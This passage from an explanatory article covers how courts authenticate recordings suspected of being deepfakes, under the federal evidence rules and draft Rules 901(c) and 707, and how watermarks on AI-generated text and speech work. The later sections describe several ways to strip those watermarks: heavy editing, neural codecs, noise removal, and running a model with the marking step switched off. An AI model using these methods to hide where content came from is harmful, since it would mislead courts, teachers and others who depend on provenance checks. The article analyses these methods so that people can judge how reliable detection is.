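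Better voice generators would not change these two figures much, because faking a device's contents takes different skills from generating a voice and usually requires access to the device. The 2% would rise if more people learned those skills. Secure storage and custody are therefore at least as important as acoustic analysis.

Almost none of this evidence is available for the Moss clip. Hany Farid found that the metadata suggested an iPhone, and an examiner could test this by comparing the file's structure with that of test recordings from the same model. But copies from social media can't replace the original, and there are no custody records, known location or device to check. The person who made the recording could supply most of the missing evidence by handing over the phone.

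## What courts require of a disputed recording

A US federal court can let a jury hear a recording that no forensic examiner has looked at. The judge decides whether the jury may hear it, and the jury then decides whether it is genuine. An expert's opinion about the recording, including one based on an AI detector, has to pass a much stricter test than the recording itself. This difference explains much of the current argument about deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI).

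### An easy test for the recording

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a recording must produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the recording is what the party claims it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could find it genuine. A judge who thinks a recording is probably fake must still generally admit it if a reasonable juror could disagree.

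The rule lists ways to do this. A witness with knowledge can testify that the item is what the proponent claims, someone familiar with a voice can identify it, or the proponent can show that the process that produced the item gives accurate results.

Identifying a voice used to be good evidence because few impersonators could fool a friend or colleague. Now suppose that people who know a speaker recognise the voice in 95% of genuine recordings and 90% of good clones (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is then about 0.95, so recognising the voice hardly changes the odds that a recording is a clone, though it still satisfies Rule 901(a).

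### A harder test for the detector

Rule 702 governs expert opinion. The side offering the opinion must show the judge that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Lawyers call the "more likely than not" standard a preponderance of the evidence.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions that help a judge decide whether a method is reliable: whether it can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether there are standards for using it, and whether specialists generally accept it. A poor answer to one question doesn't automatically rule a method out.

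If the Jeremy Moss clip became evidence in a lawsuit, a colleague who had often heard Moss speak could testify that the voice was his. That would probably satisfy Rule 901(a), even though nobody knows who made the recording. If one side also offered a detector's result, the judge would need to know how often that detector is wrong about short clips that have passed through social media. The leading ASVspoof systems had equal error rates between 3.3% and 26.6%, depending on the test recordings, and nobody knows which of those tests best matches the clip. Examiners also lack a validated method for the task. A careful judge could therefore admit the clip but exclude the detector's result, whatever it was.

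A legal article in the 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, describes two more problems with detectors. Developers keep changing them, so the same file may get a different score later. Detectors also usually give a score, such as "86% likely to be a deepfake," without listing other possible explanations for it, such as compression.

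A judge may still admit a detector's result, because judges have wide discretion and have often admitted older forensic methods, such as handwriting comparison, without good error rates. Excluding the result can hurt honest parties on either side. The jury may hear a clone of a defendant's voice without learning that a detector flagged it, or the owner of a genuine recording may be unable to tell the jury that a detector passed it.

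### What settled two disputes

In two recent federal cases, courts relied mainly on witnesses and on the people who kept the files. The first was *Burnley v. Valentin*, in Virginia. Burnley had settled harassment claims against his neighbours and the police, and one settlement barred him from contacting another party's employers about that party, Walburn. In a recorded call, someone using the name Tyrone Jackson then disparaged Walburn to Walburn's employer. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Contract* (2026) reports that Burnley denied making the call and argued that the court could not identify him by voice comparison alone. He also claimed that someone had used AI to clone his voice.

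Magistrate Judge Mark Colombell heard the recording at a hearing on 4 March 2026. Two weeks later he ruled that it was authentic and that nobody had materially altered it, on evidence that included two sworn declarations, according to eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic, Rules Court, Rejecting Deepfake Claims* (2026). In a memo to the committee, Daniel Capra, the law professor who is its reporter (main drafter), instead emphasizes the court's reliance on a witness who knew Burnley's voice. He objects that voice clones can fool such witnesses.

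Someone who took a call can identify the voice and also swear that the call happened and that the recording matches it. The remaining possibility would be that a third person phoned with a cloned voice to frame Burnley, and a judge can assess who had the motive and means to do that.

The other case, *DeMissie v. Ford*, arose from an altercation between a man and casino security guards in Nevada. DeMissie claimed that someone had used deepfake technology to insert words he never said into the casino and police footage. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. The police department's systems administrator declared that the department could not add sound or pictures to its footage, and a forensic analyst for Caesars, the casino company, reported that the files were authentic.

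The judge also reviewed the casino footage and found no sign of alteration, but a good fake could pass that kind of review. The declaration and the analyst's report probably mattered more, and DeMissie offered nothing to rebut them. Both came from the side he accused, so he might have done better with an expert of his own. He also had to prove tampering by a preponderance of the evidence, because he was asking the court to act against the other side for altering evidence. The ruling therefore doesn't show what would have happened under Rule 901(a) alone.

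### The draft rule on deepfakes

Capra thinks that a familiar voice should not be enough when there is real evidence of fakery. The committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c) to deal with this. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the current text, which has two steps:

- The party challenging the item (the opponent) must present evidence sufficient to support a finding that generative AI fabricated some or all of it. Simply calling it a deepfake isn't enough.
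- If the opponent succeeds, the judge may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

The party offering the recording would then have to persuade the judge before the jury heard it. According to the draft's explanatory note, a witness who recognises the recording as genuine would not ordinarily be enough at this stage. If the judge admits the recording, the opponent can still tell the jury that it is fake, much as a defendant can dispute an admitted confession.

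A February 2026 ruling by New York's highest court, *Matter of M.S.*, shows how judges can disagree without such a rule. One side in a family court case offered videos as proof of abuse, and the court held, by four votes to three, that the party had not properly authenticated them. Much of the footage accurately showed the home, but the majority pointed out that most fabricated videos include details of real places. That was a good point, since someone with access to real footage can reproduce those details in a fake. The dissenters answered that the other side had produced no evidence of a deepfake, and that in future anyone could force an opponent to hire a video expert just by raising the possibility. They were also right about that cost, and they cited the draft federal rule as a better solution.

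The committee has not settled how much the opponent must produce. At its May 2026 meeting, Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs it, suggested that a sworn statement, such as one saying the defendant isn't the person in a video, might be enough. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the statement sufficient. If a sworn denial is enough, the first step will stop only people unwilling to lie under oath, but if more is required, the victim of a good voice clone may have little else to offer.

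Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department similarly asked how anyone could make the required showing if deepfakes were undetectable. Capra suggested looking beyond the content, for instance at the device the item came from. But the proponent or the police often have the device, and the opponent may not get to examine it. In *United States v. Martinez*, a 2026 case in California, a defendant who claimed that wiretap recordings were fabricated asked to inspect the original recording equipment, and the court refused.

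A detector's flag might also satisfy the first step, although the draft doesn't settle whether the detector would have to meet Rule 702. At the second step, the judge might consider a detector result that the jury couldn't hear, because under Rule 104(a) judges deciding whether evidence is admissible don't have to follow the rules of evidence, except those on privilege.

The draft applies only to generative AI, so a recording from which someone cut the word "not" with an ordinary audio editor would still have to pass only the easy test. But a judge may not know how a fake was made. Berman's *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio* discusses the recording of a school principal near Baltimore. One forensic expert found AI-generated content in it and the other suspected splicing, so they would have disagreed about whether the draft rule applied. Some committee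 members asked whether the rule should cover every alleged fake. Capra had reservations, because this would change settled law in many areas, including the authentication of social media posts.

### The draft rule on AI output

Most detectors are AI systems, so the committee's other draft, Rule 707, would often apply to their results. It covers AI output that a party offers without an expert, as when a paralegal uploads a recording to a website and prints the result. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to that printout because no expert is giving an opinion.

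Capra's memo includes a test in which NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, removed the visible logo from videos made with OpenAI's generator Sora and asked three chatbots about them. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. Without a reliability requirement, someone could offer a chatbot's answer as evidence that a video was real.

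Under revised Rule 707, the party offering the evidence would have to meet the same four requirements as under Rule 702. That party would ordinarily need an expert who could explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate, even if nobody can explain the system. Under the draft's note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in conditions similar to the case, whether its training data suit the people involved, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it.

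If the dispute were about an essay, Pangram might do fairly well on some of these points, because Jabarian and Imas tested it independently. A speech detector would do worse, because its training data might be secret, its results on phone calls might come only from its seller, and the other side might have no way to test it.

The committee published an earlier version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. By the February 2026 deadline it had received 59 written comments, of which three supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the wording would let in more unreliable testimony rather than less. Other critics worried that the rule would let parties introduce AI conclusions without a human expert whom the other side could cross-examine. The requirement that parties ordinarily have an expert partly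 addresses this concern, although a party might still present the output at trial without one after persuading the judge that it was reliable.

### Fifteen judges out of 931

The committee's main reason for not proposing Rule 901(c) is that few judges have encountered deepfake disputes. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked all federal trial judges whether a party had ever challenged a video, photograph or audio item in their cases as a deepfake. Of the 931 who responded (45% of those asked), 15 said yes. Ten of the 15 had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28.

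Some of these challenges were not clearly about deepfakes. Only four judges gave enough detail for the researchers to find the case. One dispute concerned a zoomed-in clip of footage that the court had already admitted, and another produced little guidance because the expert report arrived too late.

The survey counted challenges, so it missed any fake that nobody challenged. People usually know whether they said something, so someone who hears a clone of their own voice in court will probably object. But there may be no one to contradict an invented threat from a stranger or a faked recording of someone who has died. Many defendants also plead guilty before anyone tests the evidence. The survey is therefore better evidence that faked recordings of a party's own voice are rare in federal court than that fakes in general are.

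One of the judges reported a Texas case in which an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later dropped the case without giving a reason. The truth came out in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, cautions that nobody has established that generative AI produced the evidence, and adds that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination caught it.

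The fakes that courts catch may also be unusually poor. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing case, the plaintiffs offered videos of a supposed witness who spoke in a monotone and whose mouth didn't match the words. The metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6, although the plaintiffs' account required features found only on much newer phones. The judge dismissed the case as a punishment but said the court lacked the time, money and expertise to check the plaintiffs' other suspicious exhibits.

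State courts handle most family disputes, and the survey didn't cover them. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told NBC News that his wife could easily clone his voice to make a threatening message, take it to a courthouse and obtain a restraining order against him. Erica Yew, a California judge, believes AI fakes reach courts much more often than is publicly reported, and knows of no central place where courts can record them. These are impressions rather than counts, but they concern courts where a judge may have to act quickly on one recording.

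### Act now or wait?

The idea for a deepfake rule came partly from Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and the law professor Maura Grossman. In 2024, Grimm argued in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that fake evidence was not new, but that such convincing fakes had never been available to so many people. The next year, the committee decided to keep a draft rule ready for quick use without publishing it for comment, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*.

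At the May 2026 meeting, supporters of publishing Rule 901(c) stressed how slowly the process moves. Even if the committee had published the rule that summer, it could not have taken effect before 1 December 2028. Supporters also argued that a convincing recording has an unusual effect on jurors, and that the existing test is too easy to meet once an opponent has real evidence that the recording is fake.

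Members who wanted to wait replied that judges have dealt with forgeries for a long time and that offering a fake in court is already a crime. Shapiro warned that the rule might encourage more deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to routinely hire experts. She also doubted that the judge would do better than the jury if the fakes were so hard to detect.

Rule 707 prompted a similar argument. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness told a January hearing that he had found no case in which a party offered generative AI conclusions without an expert. But Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the May meeting that defenders were already seeing AI output of this kind. She distinguished software that only copies a phone's contents from AI that analyses them to find patterns or infer relationships.

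The committee postponed both drafts and planned a conference with technical experts and trial lawyers for the autumn. Furman's report went to the judiciary's Standing Committee, which oversees rule changes, for its meeting on 3–4 June, with both drafts listed for information only. That month Furman revealed that a deepfake video on social media had shown him as a Nazi, according to Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule*.

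By October the committee was again asking whether it needed either rule. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes the October symposium as a chance to judge whether the drafts were necessary and workable. OpenAI and Meta warned about the use of deepfakes in court while judges were considering the proposals. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. It cited worries about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

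The small number of known cases is a reasonable argument against an urgent rule, but the number would also be low if many fakes went unnoticed. Waiting for more cases may therefore reveal only the fakes that are bad enough to catch. The other argument for delay is that judges can cope with existing tools, but its strength depends on the court. In 2026, an Iowa appeals court rejected a defendant's deepfake claim because he had no evidence for it, and the draft rule would also require such evidence. New York's highest court instead put the burden on the party offering the video.

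### Can judges and jurors tell?

The federal rules leave the final decision on authenticity to people, usually jurors. In *The Authentication Illusion* (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026), Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested how well people can tell authentic material from AI-generated material. They asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages.

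Overall, the participants did modestly but significantly worse than chance. They were at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text. They too readily accepted synthetic images and audio as genuine and dismissed genuine video and text as fake. Legal training gave no advantage.

The participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about the kind of material they judged worst. Their confidence fell after the task, but the drop had little to do with how well each person had done. A juror who says "I'm sure that's his voice" may therefore be no more reliable than one who hesitates.

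Scoring below chance suggests that the items contained clues but people misread them, for example by taking the awkwardness of a real video for a sign of AI. If every participant judged all 28 items, the study has nearly 50,000 answers, enough to make even a small difference from chance statistically significant. But the result could depend heavily on which items the researchers chose, because with only 28, a few strange genuine videos or very good fakes could change it. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, listeners did better than chance even on the voices they found hardest, so people could easily do somewhat better on other recordings too.

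Participants also judged the items without other evidence, whereas jurors hear witnesses and see how each side explains where a recording came from. The study is strong evidence against relying on people's eyes and ears, but it doesn't measure how often full trials reach the wrong answer.

The study weakens one of Capra's arguments for Rule 901(c). He expects judges to become better than jurors at spotting deepfakes because they deal with the question repeatedly. Lawyers and judges in the study had no such advantage, and a judge who wrongly admits a fake will seldom find out, so experience alone may teach little. The draft rule could still help, because a judge who has to be persuaded can ask for the phone, the custody records or an expert instead of just listening to the recording.

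Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose a version with an easier first step. The opponent would need only a specific, articulable reason to believe that AI had generated or materially altered the item. A person could presumably meet this by explaining that they were in hospital when the supposed conversation took place, without finding a flaw in the sound. The proponent would then have to prove authenticity by a preponderance of the evidence. Courts would routinely consider technical screening, the item's origin, its chain of custody and expert help, and would not treat any single tool as decisive. This would probably lead to more hearings than the committee's draft, but it would also give the target of a good clone a better chance of a hearing.

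### The liar's dividend

As people learn how easy it is to fake a recording, it becomes easier to dismiss a genuine one as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit to dishonest people the "liar's dividend". Without creating any AI content, someone caught on tape can claim the recording is fake and leave the other side to prove that it is real.

Judges already have some ways to stop unsupported claims that evidence is fake. Under Rule 403, they can exclude evidence that would mainly confuse or mislead the jury. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing linked the demonstration to the messages in the case. Judges can also restrain lawyers who make such claims. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a New York federal court overturned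 a judgment for the defence because its lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

Courts don't always use these powers. In the *Martinez* wiretap case, the judge said the defendant was free to argue fabrication to the jury, and the Iowa defendant told his jury, without offering any support, that the video was fake. Capra objects to both. The first step in draft Rule 901(c) is partly meant to keep bare accusations from triggering a full inquiry. But the draft governs whether the jury gets the recording, so judges would still need their existing powers to keep unsupported accusations out of closing arguments.

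Ed Cheng, a law professor, thinks special rules are unnecessary. He argues that if fakes become common, jurors will trust all recordings less and rely on the witness who presents them, as they already do with other evidence. Capra answers that jurors could be fooled for a long time before they adjust, and that a general loss of trust would affect genuine recordings as well as fakes.

Each of them is right in some cases. Suppose that one disputed recording in five is fake. Under the invented figures used earlier, finding the recording on the original device with a matching log divides the odds of a fake by 45, which lowers the probability to about 0.6%. General suspicion hardly damages that recording's credibility. A copy from social media with no known history still has a 20% chance of being fake, and a liar can exploit that doubt whether the copy is real or not. Cheng's solution works for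 people who can produce a source, but it would hurt honest people who can't.

Canada has so far relied on its existing law. Under the Canada Evidence Act, the party offering an electronic document needs evidence "capable of supporting a finding" that it is what it seems to be, which is close to the American test. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

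*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes new guidance for Canadian judges that takes the same approach. The guidance isn't binding and creates no new law. Under it, judges should neither accept a claim that a recording is fake just because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration, and should decide it on the rest of the evidence. Canadian lawyers expect both more deepfakes and more accusations that real evidence is fake, according to *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (Mach, 2026), so judges may have to decide such claims more often.

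## Watermarks placed by the generator

A judge who applies the *Daubert* questions asks about a method's error rate. The makers of speech detectors can only estimate theirs from test recordings, but the maker of a text watermark can calculate how often unmarked text would show the pattern by chance, because it inserts the pattern itself.

### Counting marked words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described the best-known scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then draws the next token at random according to the scores. The watermark acts just before the draw:

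1. A function takes the last few tokens and a secret key and returns a number that looks random.
2. That number selects a fixed share of the vocabulary, called γ (gamma), as "green". After different tokens, the function selects a different green list.
3. The generator adds a bonus to the score of every green token and draws as usual, so it leans towards green tokens.

To check a text, the reader needs the key but not the model or the prompt. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the usual measure of how far the count is above chance, for a text of *T* tokens of which *G* are green:

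z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

Chance alone would make γT tokens green, and the square root is the standard deviation of that number.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, about 150 words, and γ is 0.25. By chance, 50 tokens would be green, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the generator's preference for green tokens raises the count to 90, z is 40 divided by 6.1, or about 6.5. Only about one in 1.5 billion unmarked texts would contain at least that many green tokens. If heavy editing then reduces the count to 60, z falls to about 1.6. Roughly 6% of unmarked texts would score at least as high, so the count would be very weak evidence of a watermark.

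The editor can do this without replacing most of the words. Each changed token also changes the green lists for the tokens after it, because the reader builds every list from the preceding tokens. If each list depends on one preceding token, changing half of the tokens at random brings the count down from 90 to about 60. If it depends on four, changing a quarter has about the same effect. Longer contexts therefore make the watermark easier to remove by editing, though they also make it harder for outsiders to work out the green lists.

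A longer text can make up for the damage. At the same 30% share of green tokens, a text of 1,200 tokens would have a z-score of 4, a score that about one in 30,000 unmarked texts would reach.

### Why better generators don't raise the false positive rate

The key decides which tokens are green, so someone writing without it can't favour them. Each token has a chance γ of being green whether the writer is a novelist, a student working in a second language or another company's model. If a future model matched human writing exactly, a detector that relies on differences between the two would fail. The watermark reader's false positive rate wouldn't change, because its formula contains no description of human writing.

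Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, add that detectors' bias against second-language writers doesn't carry over directly to watermarks, since a watermark reader scores text against a key and ignores style. But how often it catches marked text could differ between languages.

The usual shortcut for this calculation treats z as a draw from a normal curve. It puts the chance of 90 green tokens at one in 30 billion, about 20 times too low. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also finds that the shortcut gives more false positives than expected, and shows that the exact binomial calculation is strictly valid only if each token has an independent chance of being green. Repetition also causes errors. If a phrase that happens to be mostly green appears ten times, the same coincidence counts ten times, so good detectors count each combination of context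 and token only once.

The promised rate is also an average over all possible keys, but a company may use one key for billions of texts. A stock phrase that happens to be green under that key is then green for everyone who writes it.

False positives also become more likely as more watermark keys are checked. Someone who checks an essay with ten companies' watermark detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag. Each detector would need a rate of about 0.1% to keep that chance near 1%.

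Better generators could still make watermarked text harder to detect. When a model assigns most of the probability to one next word, the watermark has less influence on which word is chosen, so the true positive rate could fall while the false positive rate stays the same.

### Short and predictable text

If 45% of the tokens are green, z grows with the square root of the text's length, from 2.3 at 25 tokens to 4.6 at 100 and 6.5 at 200. A short message therefore can't reach a convincing score even if nobody has edited it.

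Predictable text is hard to watermark at any length. Suppose the bonus multiplies a green token's odds by 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the chance of the green one rises from 50% to 88%. But if one word already has a 99.9% chance and isn't green, the alternatives together rise from 0.1% to at most 0.7%, so the model will almost certainly still write that word.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Code, sums and quotations have many such places. Proofread text does too, because the model mostly copies the writer's words and chooses only the corrections.

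### Marks that outsiders can't see

The green-list scheme changes what the model writes by making green tokens more common than they would otherwise be. Other schemes keep the probability of each word the same and change only the source of the randomness. Anthropic traces these schemes to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

In that scheme, the key and the preceding tokens determine a number *R* between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. The generator then writes the word with the largest R^(1/p), where *p* is the word's probability under the model. Anthropic's example sentence begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. If *R* is 0.70 for "overcast" and 0.80 for "grey", the results are 0.55 and 0.57, so the generator writes "grey". Over all possible keys, it writes "grey" exactly 40% of the time.

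The reader recomputes *R* for each word in the text. In unmarked text, *R* averages 0.5. In marked text, a word that had probability *p* of being chosen has an average *R* of 1/(1 + *p*). This is 0.91 for a word that had a 10% chance, 0.67 for a 50% chance, and 0.5 for a word that was certain, which therefore gives no signal.

Such a scheme is consistent with the TV bound. If human and machine writing had the same distribution, no one without the key could do better than guessing. But a reader with the key compares human writing with what the generator produces under that particular key, and those two distributions can differ greatly.

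Suppose that people and a model both choose evenly among 1,000 possible answers to a question. Once the key is fixed, the model always gives the same answer, which a person would give once in 1,000 times. For a reader with the key, the total variation distance (TV) between the model's answers and people's is 0.999. Someone without the key can't predict which answer it will select, so all 1,000 remain equally likely to them.

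In this example, everyone who asks the question gets the same answer. Companies don't want that, so they mix in fresh randomness, which weakens the signal. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) proves that no scheme of this kind can get more evidence from a token than the entropy (unpredictability) that the key removes from it. If human and AI answers were otherwise identical and a whole answer had only 0.1 nats of entropy, Pinsker's inequality would limit the reader's total variation distance (TV) to 0.22.

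### How well text watermarks work

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, chooses each token through a tournament. The generator draws several candidate tokens from the model's own distribution, and the key gives each one a value. The candidates compete in pairs, the one with the higher value advances, and the generator outputs the final winner. One configuration leaves the distribution of any single response unchanged, while another gives a stronger signal but weakens that guarantee. Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude.

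Nemecek and colleagues tested the public code, in the configuration that leaves single responses unchanged, on two small open-weight models. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector identified 39% of 200-token watermarked prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. For code, the AUROC was 0.55 and 0.57, close to guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark.

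The watermark did little harm to the output. In prose, it changed the text no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did. For code, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by three percentage points with one model and didn't fall with the other.

Sander and colleagues, who work at Meta, got much better detection from the same family of schemes. They generated 200-token answers with a different model and held the false positive rate at 0.1%. They also tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, in which a smaller model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. The table gives the share of marked answers that the reader caught:

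| Scheme | Ordinary generation | With speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal (Meta, older) | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain (OpenAI) | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 (Meta, new) | 91% | 89% |

The team was comparing its new method with its rivals', and textGrain reached 84% with the speculative decoding method that OpenAI designed for it, with some loss of speed. SynthID-Text's 89% here and 39% in the other test come from different models, prompts and settings. Nemecek and colleagues also used the simplest reader, which averages the values, although Google's code includes a trained one. An error rate for SynthID-Text is therefore hard to interpret without the settings used, and neither Google nor Anthropic has disclosed how it calibrates its reader.

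OpenAI publishes detection rates for textGrain, measured on answers to 500 prompts in each of 24 EU languages. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found the mark in 69.0% of marked texts in Spanish and 42.2% in Romanian. A flag on a Romanian text is therefore strong evidence that the text is marked, with a likelihood ratio of about 42, but the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that it is unmarked, with a ratio of about 0.6. OpenAI can strengthen the mark in languages where detection is weak, and this brought some gains in its tests.

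### Marks in speech

Audio has much more room for a watermark than text does, because a system can change a recording in thousands of places without anyone hearing it. According to Google DeepMind, SynthID converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, adds the watermark there, and converts the result back into sound. The company says the watermark survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes in speed.

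ElevenLabs has adopted SynthID. In *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher reports a high detection rate and a low false positive rate but gives neither number. A company can choose a watermark on that basis, but an expert witness would have trouble defending a detection result without those numbers.

SynthID's image watermark has better published figures. According to the trade publication PPC Land, one version detected 99.72% of watermarked images with the false positive rate set at 0.1%.

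Researchers have more thoroughly tested speech watermarks whose code is public. AudioSeal, one of the best known, uses two neural networks trained together. One adds a faint sound to the speech, and the other scores each instant of a recording for that sound and averages the scores. WavMark also adds a faint sound, but its detector tries to recover a string of bits and compares it with a known message.

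O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, put marks into 200 five-second clips of clean speech, processed them in various ways and set the false positive rate at 1%. The table shows the share of marked clips that each reader still caught:

| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 100% | 100% |
| Opus compression | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated room echo | 96% | 98% |
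| Moderate background noise | 100% | 0% |
| Three of eight neural codecs | 100% | 0% |
| The other five neural codecs | 0–1% | 0% |
| Neural noise removal | 2–4% | 0% |

The designers trained these marks to survive traditional compression, but neural codecs rebuild the speech from a compact description that usually omits the mark. The processed clips still sounded good, so a listener would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

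The echo figures are the closest in this test to re-recording, but O'Reilly and colleagues simulated the echo on a computer and tested it alone. A real re-recording combines echo, noise and filtering, and may then go through a phone's noise removal, so a watermark would probably survive less often than these figures suggest.

Even the results for ordinary compression are unsettled. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (2026) reports that AudioSeal failed after Opus, a format that many messaging apps use for voice notes. Opus can compress speech lightly or heavily, which may explain why results differ. An examiner would have to know which setting applied to the disputed file.

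### When the reader itself is a neural network

O'Reilly and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of processing, but someone who doesn't know a clip's history has to use one threshold for everything. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) shows how AudioSeal can fail in that case. After one pass through a neural codec called Mimi, the watermark reader flagged 0.2% of marked clips. After eight passes it flagged 22.5%, but only because the codec raised the scores of all speech, and the reader now also flagged 10.5% of unmarked clips. After eight passes through another codec, EnCodec, it flagged 82.3% of marked clips and 75.3% of unmarked ones, so a flag would be only about 1.1 times as likely on a marked clip as on an unmarked one.

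The false positive rate of a text watermark can be calculated, but a reader like this gets its scores from a trained network, so its error rate has to be measured on recordings like the disputed one. A reader that looks for a fixed message is closer to the text case. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) counts a WavMark detection only if all 16 bits of a known pattern match. If unmarked speech produced random bits, that would happen once in 65,536 clips, but a network's output on unmarked speech may not be random.

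Newer watermarks last longer. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* proposes a speech watermark that was still detected in 80.7% of clips after eight passes through the Mimi codec, while the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of unmarked clips. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that training a watermark to survive two neural codecs also helped it survive others.

These improvements help only with future recordings, because a clip keeps the watermark it got when someone generated it. If a codec released in 2027 destroys watermarks added in 2026, no later software can recover them. By contrast, developers can retrain a detector that doesn't rely on watermarks and run it on a clip from last year.

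### The impossibility theorem

Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can withstand a sufficiently capable attacker. The theorem assumes that the attacker can do two things:

- judge whether an altered output is still a good response to the prompt;
- make alterations that often preserve the quality, and that can reach a wide range of other good responses.

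Such an attacker can always obtain a response of about the same quality with no detectable watermark. This is true of any watermark that keeps the output good, including ones not yet invented, and the attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme.

The theorem relies on a low false positive rate, which a watermark needs to be useful. If the detector rarely flags unmarked text, only a tiny share of all good responses can carry the mark, so an attacker who can reach good responses of every kind will nearly always end up with an unmarked one.

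Both assumptions are open to dispute. Judging quality is easy for a product review but hard for a long legal brief, where a small change can introduce a mistake that the attacker doesn't notice. Some cryptographers assume instead that the attacker knows less about good writing than the model does, and prove that removing certain marks must then damage the text.

The second assumption fails when there are few good responses, as with a short piece of code that has to be exact. But such outputs also leave little room for a watermark, so this exception doesn't help watermarking much.

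For text, an attacker who meets both conditions has little need for the marked model, because an unmarked model good enough to rewrite an essay and judge the result could have written the essay. The theorem matters more for speech marks, because a person can judge by ear whether a clip still sounds like the speaker, and many slightly different sound waves sound the same. O'Reilly and colleagues confirmed that someone who knows nothing about a scheme can remove current speech marks with little loss of quality.

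People also disagree about what the theorem's attacker has achieved. Anthropic argues that it is debatable whether a text is still AI-generated once someone has replaced every word. That view is reasonable for a company that wants to label its own output, but a teacher who asked for a student's own argument would still care where the argument came from.

Nemecek and colleagues point out that the theorem rules out a permanent watermark but does not show that watermarks are easy to remove. A tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on GitHub, a code-sharing site, within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Many people who paste AI text into an email never try to remove a watermark.

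### Generators that leave no mark

Anyone can avoid a watermark by using a generator that doesn't add one. Google describes SynthID Text as a "logits processor", which works on the model's scores after the model has calculated them. This step is separate from the model's weights, so a person who runs a downloaded model decides whether to switch it on. The audio watermarks AudioSeal and WavMark are also added in a separate step, which a user could skip. Researchers have trained models to produce marked text without a separate step, but anyone who downloads such a model can train it further, which may weaken the mark.

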